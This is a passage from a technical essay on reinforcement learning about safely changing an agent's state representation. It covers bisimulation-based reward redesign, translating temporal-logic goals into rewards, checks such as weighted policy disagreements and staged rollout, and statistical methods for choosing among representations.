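If merged states really are similar, designing a reward for them can work well. Devidze uses this to make reward design practical in large problems. The aim is a new reward that leads to the same behaviour but is faster to learn from. The method has three steps:

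1. Build the abstract MDP, giving equal weight to all ground states within an abstract state, and solve it.
2. Design a new reward $\hat R_\phi$ for the abstract MDP that has the same optimal policies as the original abstract reward.
3. Lift the new reward to the ground states by setting $\hat R(s,a) = \hat R_\phi(\phi(s),a)$.

Suppose merged states differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in their original rewards and by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total in their probabilities of reaching the abstract states. If a second condition also holds, any policy that is optimal for the lifted reward loses at most

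$$\frac{2\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

of the original reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. At a discount of 0.9 and with $R_{\max} = 1$, this is $200\epsilon_R + 450\epsilon_T$. All of this loss comes from merging the states. Redesigning the reward adds nothing.

The second condition strictly limits how far the true transitions can differ from a ground model rebuilt from the abstract one by dividing each abstract state's probability evenly among its ground states. At a discount of 0.9, the total difference can be at most about 0.0056 times the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one. Even the original vase problem fails this condition, because the even division gives each arrival state a probability of 0.5, while the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

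But the condition is unnecessary for an exact bisimulation. A lifted reward is the same for all merged states by construction, so the merge is still a bisimulation under the new reward. The abstract optimal policies are therefore also optimal on the ground states, regardless of how the probabilities divide within each group.

The theorem gives no useful bound when the merged states can't represent the reward correction. Once the designer adds a penalty of 5 for leaving a broken vase, $\epsilon_R$ is 5 and the bound on the loss is at least 1,000, although no policy could lose more than 50.

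### Translating goals from temporal logic

Some designers state the goal in temporal logic, for instance "eventually reach the door" or "never enter the kitchen", instead of choosing rewards by hand. The agent should maximise the probability of meeting the goal. Standard learning algorithms need a reward, so someone still has to translate the goal into one, usually without knowing the transition probabilities.

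Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this is impossible in general for discounted rewards, even for reaching a single target. In their counterexample, the robot chooses between a quick, risky route and a slow, certain one. Suppose the risky route reaches the door at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good. The certain route leads to a waiting room, from which the robot gets to the door with probability 0.01 on each step. If reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.9 and the certain one only about 0.08, so the robot takes the risky route even though the certain one always reaches the door eventually.

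A discount of 0.999 would fix this case, since the certain route would be worth about 0.91. But if the chance of leaving the waiting room falls to 0.001 per step, the robot chooses wrongly again. For any reward and discount fixed in advance, some transition probabilities lead to the wrong choice, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. So a merge or split that changes the estimated probabilities can break a translation that used to work.

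Alur and colleagues also consider translations that may change the MDP as well as the reward, for example by adding states. They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards is robust when the goal is to reach a target or avoid a danger. A translation is robust if every policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the goal.

Long-run average reward per step works better. If the robot receives 1 on every step after it first reaches the door, its expected average equals the probability of getting there, which is 0.9 for the risky route and 1 for the certain one. This requires a reward machine, a reward with a memory, to record whether the robot has been at the door. Alur and colleagues left open whether every goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can also express goals such as "keep returning to the door forever", can be translated into a reward machine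 with average reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a reward machine, which uses a finite memory of past events to assign rewards, can translate LTL goals, and a wider class of goals that finite automata can recognise, into long-run average reward while preserving optimality. The memory is needed for goals such as a car visiting a petrol station exactly once and then staying away. Without it, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same long-run average reward, because a single visit doesn't affect an infinite average. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

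The general construction searches for sets of states in which the agent can stay forever while meeting the goal. It fixes one action for each state in the set, such as going from the hall to the door and from the door back to the hall, and rewards the agent only for taking those actions. If it rewarded the agent just for being in the set, a robot that should keep visiting the door could earn full reward by idling in the hall.

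The translation has drawbacks. An average over unlimited time is unaffected by any finite delay, so a robot that delivers a parcel after a million steps scores as well as one that delivers it at once. Learning is also guaranteed only in the limit, and no algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for all such goals after a bounded amount of experience.

The reward machine must also be able to detect the events it counts. If an encoder has merged the petrol station with an ordinary stretch of road, the machine can't detect a visit from the merged state. The representation must keep the machine's memory too, because a car that has already been to the station should act differently from one that hasn't, even in the same place. An engineer merging states for such a goal should therefore apply the bisimulation test to pairs of a ground state and a memory state, with the relevant events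 as labels.

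## Checking a change before and after the switch

Few real changes of representation meet the exact conditions, and worst-case bounds are usually too loose to settle whether a particular change is safe. An engineer therefore has to test the change itself. A reasonable order, from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky, is:

1. Run the old and new agents on the same logged states and note where their actions differ.
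2. Weight each disagreement by the value it costs.
3. Test whether the raw history predicts the reward or the next latent state better than the new representation does.
4. Compare the old and new rewards on matched states.
5. Switch in stages, with the old agent ready to take over.

### What a disagreement costs

If the change was meant to be an exact recoding, a single state where the agent chooses a different action after the switch reveals a mistake, unless the two actions tie. For example, an agent that still uses old state names in its $V^*$ table would choose b instead of a in $s_0$ of the running example. After other changes, some disagreement is normal, and the number of disagreements alone is weak evidence of a mistake. In Pong, each update changed the chosen action in about 5% of states without hurting the return.

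The cost of a disagreement is the value lost by taking the new action once and then following the old policy $\pi$ again. With the sign reversed, this is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The performance-difference identity, which goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), adds up these costs for a new policy $\pi'$:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

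Here $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ is the discounted fraction of steps the new policy spends in state $s$.

The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) is short. Each advantage equals the expected reward, plus the discounted old value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. Summing the discounted advantages along a run of the new policy cancels every old value except the first, which leaves the new return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$.

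In the running example, the re-planned policy takes b in $s_0$, which loses $9 - 2.8 = 6.2$. It then takes the same action in $s_2$ as the old policy would, so the total loss is 6.2. At a discount of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. If the new policy differs from the old one on 1% of its steps and loses 0.5 each time, its total loss is $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The losses have to be calculated from the old values of the old states. If the values for the merged state $m$ are estimated from a log in which $m$ was always $s_1$, the switch to b looks like a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 6.2. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) gives a simplified formula that treats the mix of true states behind an observation as fixed, which is valid only when actions don't affect which true state comes next.

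In practice $Q^\pi$ is an estimate, and it is least reliable for actions that the old agent rarely tried. If it is off by 0.1 wherever the two policies disagree, and they disagree on 1% of steps, the estimated loss is off by at most 0.1. If they disagree on every step, the estimated loss may be off by 10. The calculation therefore works best for changes that leave most actions the same. It also works when a change affects only one part of a larger system. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) gives a version for this case that compares the values of that component's actions while the other components behave as before.

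### Which states the log has to contain

The identity averages over states that the new policy visits, but a log from the old agent contains only states that the old policy visited. A few disagreements between the policies can take the new agent to states that aren't in the log. If the policies agreed in every state the old one can reach, this mismatch wouldn't matter, because the new agent would never leave those states.

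Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the agents disagree on 0.1% of logged states, with a loss of 0.05 each time. The total loss estimated from the log is 0.005. Now suppose each disagreement leads into a region the old agent never entered, where the new encoder works badly. Every action there loses 0.5, and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving on each step. The new agent then spends about 4.7% of its discounted steps in that region and loses about 2.4, nearly 500 times the estimate.

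Swapping the two policies in the identity gives an average over the old policy's states instead, but computing it requires the new policy's advantages, which are unknown before the switch.

Another option is importance sampling, which reweights logged runs according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* why this fails for long tasks. If the new policy is deterministic, the only usable runs are those in which every logged action is the one it would have chosen. If the logged actions were chosen at random from two options, about one run in 1,000 matches for ten steps, and about one in $10^{30}$ for 100 steps. A log from a deterministic old policy doesn't solve this, because it contains no runs that show what happens after the new policy chooses a different action.

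The engineer needs states that the new policy itself visits, preferably from a simulator. Without a simulator, the new agent can act for short stretches in the real environment while the old agent is ready to take over.

### What a clean log can't rule out

Suppose the agents agree on all of 3,000 independent states drawn from the new policy's visits. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.1%, a sample with no disagreements would occur about 5% of the time, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 0.1%.

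With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, a single disagreement could reduce the return by as much as 100. The possible loss is $100 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 10$, a tenth of the largest possible value. An agent that made a fatal mistake on the first step of one run in ten would have this disagreement rate of 0.001 and this loss of 10. Reducing the possible loss to 0.1 by the same method would require checking 300,000 states and finding no disagreements.

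Logged states are also rarely independent, because consecutive steps resemble each other. 3,000 steps from 30 episodes may give little more information than 30 independent samples. If none of the 30 episodes contains a disagreement, up to 9.5% of all episodes might still contain one. To get independent states with the right discounting, one can start a new run for each sample, stop it with probability $1-\gamma$ at every state, and test only the state where it stops. At a discount of 0.99, 3,000 samples then take about 300,000 steps.

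Checking takes fewer samples if it concentrates on high-stakes states, where a mistake would lose a lot of value. Suppose these make up 2% of the new policy's steps, and a disagreement in any other state reduces value by at most 0.5. If a sample of 3,000 high-stakes states contains no disagreements, the possible loss there is limited to $100 \times 0.02 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 0.2$. Another 3,000 ordinary states with no disagreements limit the rest to about 0.05. The weakness of this method is that it sorts states using old value estimates, which may miss a dangerous state.

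### Testing the latent state and the reward

An agent that will re-plan or keep learning also needs a representation that supports this. An engineer can test for this by applying the comparison from VIBES to the finished encoder. On held-out episodes, a predictor given the latent state, the action and the recent history should do no better than one given only the latent state and the action.

The data have to include every way of reaching a merged state. In the running example, a log from the old policy contains only $s_1$, so both predictors look perfect although $m$ isn't Markov. The data also have to include some reward, or a collapsed encoder will pass.

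A representation can pass the test without being Markov. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013) point out in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that a statistical test of the Markov property needs a specific alternative, such as dependence on the last $k$ steps. A predictor that receives five past steps can miss a dependence on the sixth. Some merges also fail the test but still preserve optimal values.

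To check the reward, the engineer takes situations recorded in both representations and compares the rewards that the two functions assign to each outcome. Comparing averages isn't enough, because they can agree when the individual rewards don't, as with the true and reversed rewards in the vase example. The sample should include distinctions that the designer may care about later, even if the current reward ignores them. If potential shaping was used, the engineer should remove the potential terms first, since they change individual rewards harmlessly. The engineer should make the comparison before any further training, because errors in the reward don't show up in the behaviour of a frozen policy.

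### Switching in stages

At first the new agent can run in the background, choosing actions that nobody carries out. Then it controls a small, randomly chosen share of episodes while the old agent controls the rest, and the engineer increases that share as long as the results hold up. At each stage, the engineer repeats the cost calculation on the states the new agent has reached. I would keep training switched off until the new agent has passed these stages, because otherwise one can't tell whether poor results come from the translation or from learning.

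The right baseline for the new agent's return is the old agent's return, not the new agent's predictions. In the running example, the Q-learner that settled on b earned exactly the return it predicted.

Small drops in performance are hard to detect from returns, though. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, detecting a drop of 0.5 in the average return with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 1,600 episodes per agent. Weighted disagreements can reveal a problem earlier because they leave out most of the randomness that affects both agents. Keeping a copy of the old encoder and controller makes it possible to switch back, but switching back can't undo a crash that has already happened.

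### Choosing a representation with a statistical test

Sometimes the engineer has several candidate representations and a fixed set of data. A finer one describes the environment more accurately but leaves fewer samples for each state. Jiang and colleagues bound the loss from planning on an estimated abstract model by

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl(\text{Appr} + \text{Estm}\bigr), \qquad \text{Estm} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|X||A|}{\delta}}.$$

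Appr is the error from merging states that differ, and Estm is the error from having limited data. $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of abstract states and actions, $n$ is the number of samples for the least-sampled pair of abstract state and action, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

With ten abstract states, two actions, 20,000 evenly spread samples, a discount of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.05$, Estm is about 0.58. With 100 abstract states it is about 2.1. By this measure, the finer representation is better only if it reduces Appr by more than 1.5. Both loss bounds are far above the largest possible value of 10, so they help rank the two representations but don't guarantee that either will perform well.

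Appr is unknown, so Jiang and colleagues compare a coarse representation directly with a finer one that splits its states:

1. Solve the coarse model and give each fine state the action values of the coarse state it belongs to.
2. Update these values once, using the rewards and transitions of the fine model.
3. Choose the fine representation if any value changes by at least twice the fine model's Estm (computed with $\delta/3$). Otherwise keep the coarse one.

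In the running example with equal weights, action a in $m$ is worth 6. In the fine model, it is worth 10 in $s_1$ and 2 in $s_2$, so each value differs from 6 by 4. The test splits $m$ once it has about 8,200 samples of each action in each state. It needs this many because the formula allows for values up to 100. With the example's actual maximum of 10, about 80 would be enough.

The method assumes independent samples from a distribution that covers every state and action. A log of the old policy alone contains no visits to $s_2$, so the threshold is infinite and the test keeps the harmful merge. Given suitable data, the chosen representation's loss bound is within a factor of about 21 of the better candidate's bound at a discount of 0.9, even if neither candidate is exact. With more than two candidates, each must refine the previous one, and the guarantee requires testing them from coarse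 to fine.

A new encoder usually doesn't refine the old one. If both have finitely many states, an engineer can compare the new representation with the pair (new state, old state), which refines the new representation by construction. If the pair does better on the test, the new representation has lost something that the old one contained.

Rosas proposes that a learning agent should move to a finer abstraction once its learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. He bounds the error in the estimated optimal values by the sum of these two errors, divided by $1-\gamma$. At a discount of 0.9 and an abstraction error of 0.2, reducing the learning error from 1 to 0.2 lowers the bound from 12 to 4, but further learning with the same abstraction cannot lower it below 2. The rule needs an estimate of the abstraction error, which he takes from a bisimulation metric.

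### Choosing a representation by the reward it earns

Other methods try the candidates in the real environment and judge them by regret, the difference between the reward an optimal agent would have collected and the reward the learner collected. Maillard and colleagues assume that at least one candidate is Markov and assume nothing about the others. Their algorithm runs in stages, each twice as long as the last. In a stage of about a million steps, it first tries out all the candidates, using about 10,000 steps in total, and then uses the one with the highest guaranteed reward. If the reward falls short of that guarantee, it moves on to the next candidate.

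The algorithm works without ever identifying which candidate representation is Markov, because a non-Markov one does no harm if it yields as much reward as the Markov one. The regret after $T$ steps grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

*Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) improves this to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. The paper's algorithm, UCB-MS, calculates the highest average reward plausibly achievable with each candidate, uses the candidate with the highest figure, and drops it if the actual reward falls too far short. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already claimed the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, but its proof relied on an earlier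 result that turned out to contain a mistake.

The same mistake affects the regret bound in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014), which allows for the case where no candidate is Markov. Its algorithm starts with a small guess for each candidate's approximation error and doubles it whenever the reward is too low. The paper separately proves that merging states with a model error of $\epsilon$ changes the best average reward per step by at most $\epsilon(D+1)$, where the diameter $D$ is the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect.

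The rule for dropping a candidate would need a much smaller allowance than the published one to serve as the stop rule for a staged switch. For ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10, one version could take more than a billion steps to drop a representation that earned nothing. An engineer would do better to set the limit from the normal variation in the old agent's returns. These guarantees also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A robot that can fall down the stairs doesn't meet this condition.

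In *Efficient Abstraction Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Whiteson and Kester add internal actions that select an abstraction. The agent learns which abstraction to use in the same way as it learns which other actions to take.

### Refining until a stated property is settled

In formal verification, engineers prove that a system meets a stated property, such as "the battery runs out with probability below 5%". A common method, counterexample-guided refinement, starts with a coarse model that merges states of a detailed one. If the property fails in the coarse model, the engineer checks whether the failure could also happen in the detailed model. If it couldn't, the merging caused it, so the engineer splits the states responsible and tries again, adding detail only where it is needed to check the property.

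Schmidt and colleagues choose which states to merge by looking for causes of the property. In their example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. They compute each state's probability of satisfying the property and select, for example, the states where it is high. They then look for minimal combinations of facts that guarantee membership in that set, such as "the taxi is at the charging station and the battery isn't empty". States that satisfy the same combinations become one abstract state. Whether the passenger is aboard doesn't affect the battery, so the abstract states leave it out.

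The method of calculating the merged model's transitions matters as much as the grouping. Suppose that in the running example, action a completes a delivery in $s_1$ but not in $s_2$. The best achievable probability of a completed delivery from $s_0$ is 1. After $s_1$ and $s_2$ are merged with equal weights, the averaged model gives 0.5, with nothing to indicate the error. An interval MDP keeps the lowest and highest transition probabilities instead of the average, so it gives a range from 0 to 1. A range this wide is a clear sign that the merged state needs splitting.

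Schmidt and colleagues prove that this range always contains the true value. So does the range from a third method, in which an opponent chooses the ground state behind each abstract state. An averaged model can give a value that is too low or too high. In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.6, but one merge gives 0.5 and a larger one gives 1.

In tests on 14 standard models, grouping states by a single set of causes left less than 20% of the states in 13 of them. Repeating the search for several sets gave larger models, but with narrow ranges in ten and good policies in five. Reusing causes from a small model on a larger version of it kept some policies close to optimal but made others as bad as possible, so causes found on a small model need checking again on the large one.

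The method currently requires a complete analysis of the detailed model, and finding the causes sometimes took more than 12 hours. It also covers only the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states, since the experiments didn't include rewards. It suits a switch where a detailed model exists and a few safety properties matter more than the exact return.

### Signs of each failure

| Failure | Sign | Check that would catch it |
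|---|---|---|
| Part of the agent still uses the old state names | Actions change although the recoding lost no information | Old and new actions on logged states |
| Merged states need different actions | Costly disagreements cluster in a few new states | Cost of disagreements, grouped by new state |
| An estimated map is inaccurate in unfamiliar states | The old log looks clean, but costs rise once the new agent acts | Cost of disagreements on the new agent's own states |
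| The planner treats a merged state as Markov when it isn't | The return is below the old agent's, even if it matches the new agent's predictions | History test, or Jiang and colleagues' test, on varied data |
| The encoder has collapsed | It predicts its next output well but the reward badly | Reward prediction, on data that include rewards |
| The translated reward confuses two states | None while the policy is frozen, then worse behaviour as training resumes | Rewards on matched states, outcome by outcome |
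| The new states can't express a later correction to the reward | Outcomes the designer would judge differently share one state | Matched examples that the designer has chosen |
| A merge hides a danger | A wide gap between the best and worst case | Interval or opponent model for the stated property |
| Further training erases old skills | Success on old tasks falls as the new task improves | Old tasks, repeated at every stage |
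| A very costly mistake is rare | Often none until it happens | Extra samples from states where mistakes are expensive |
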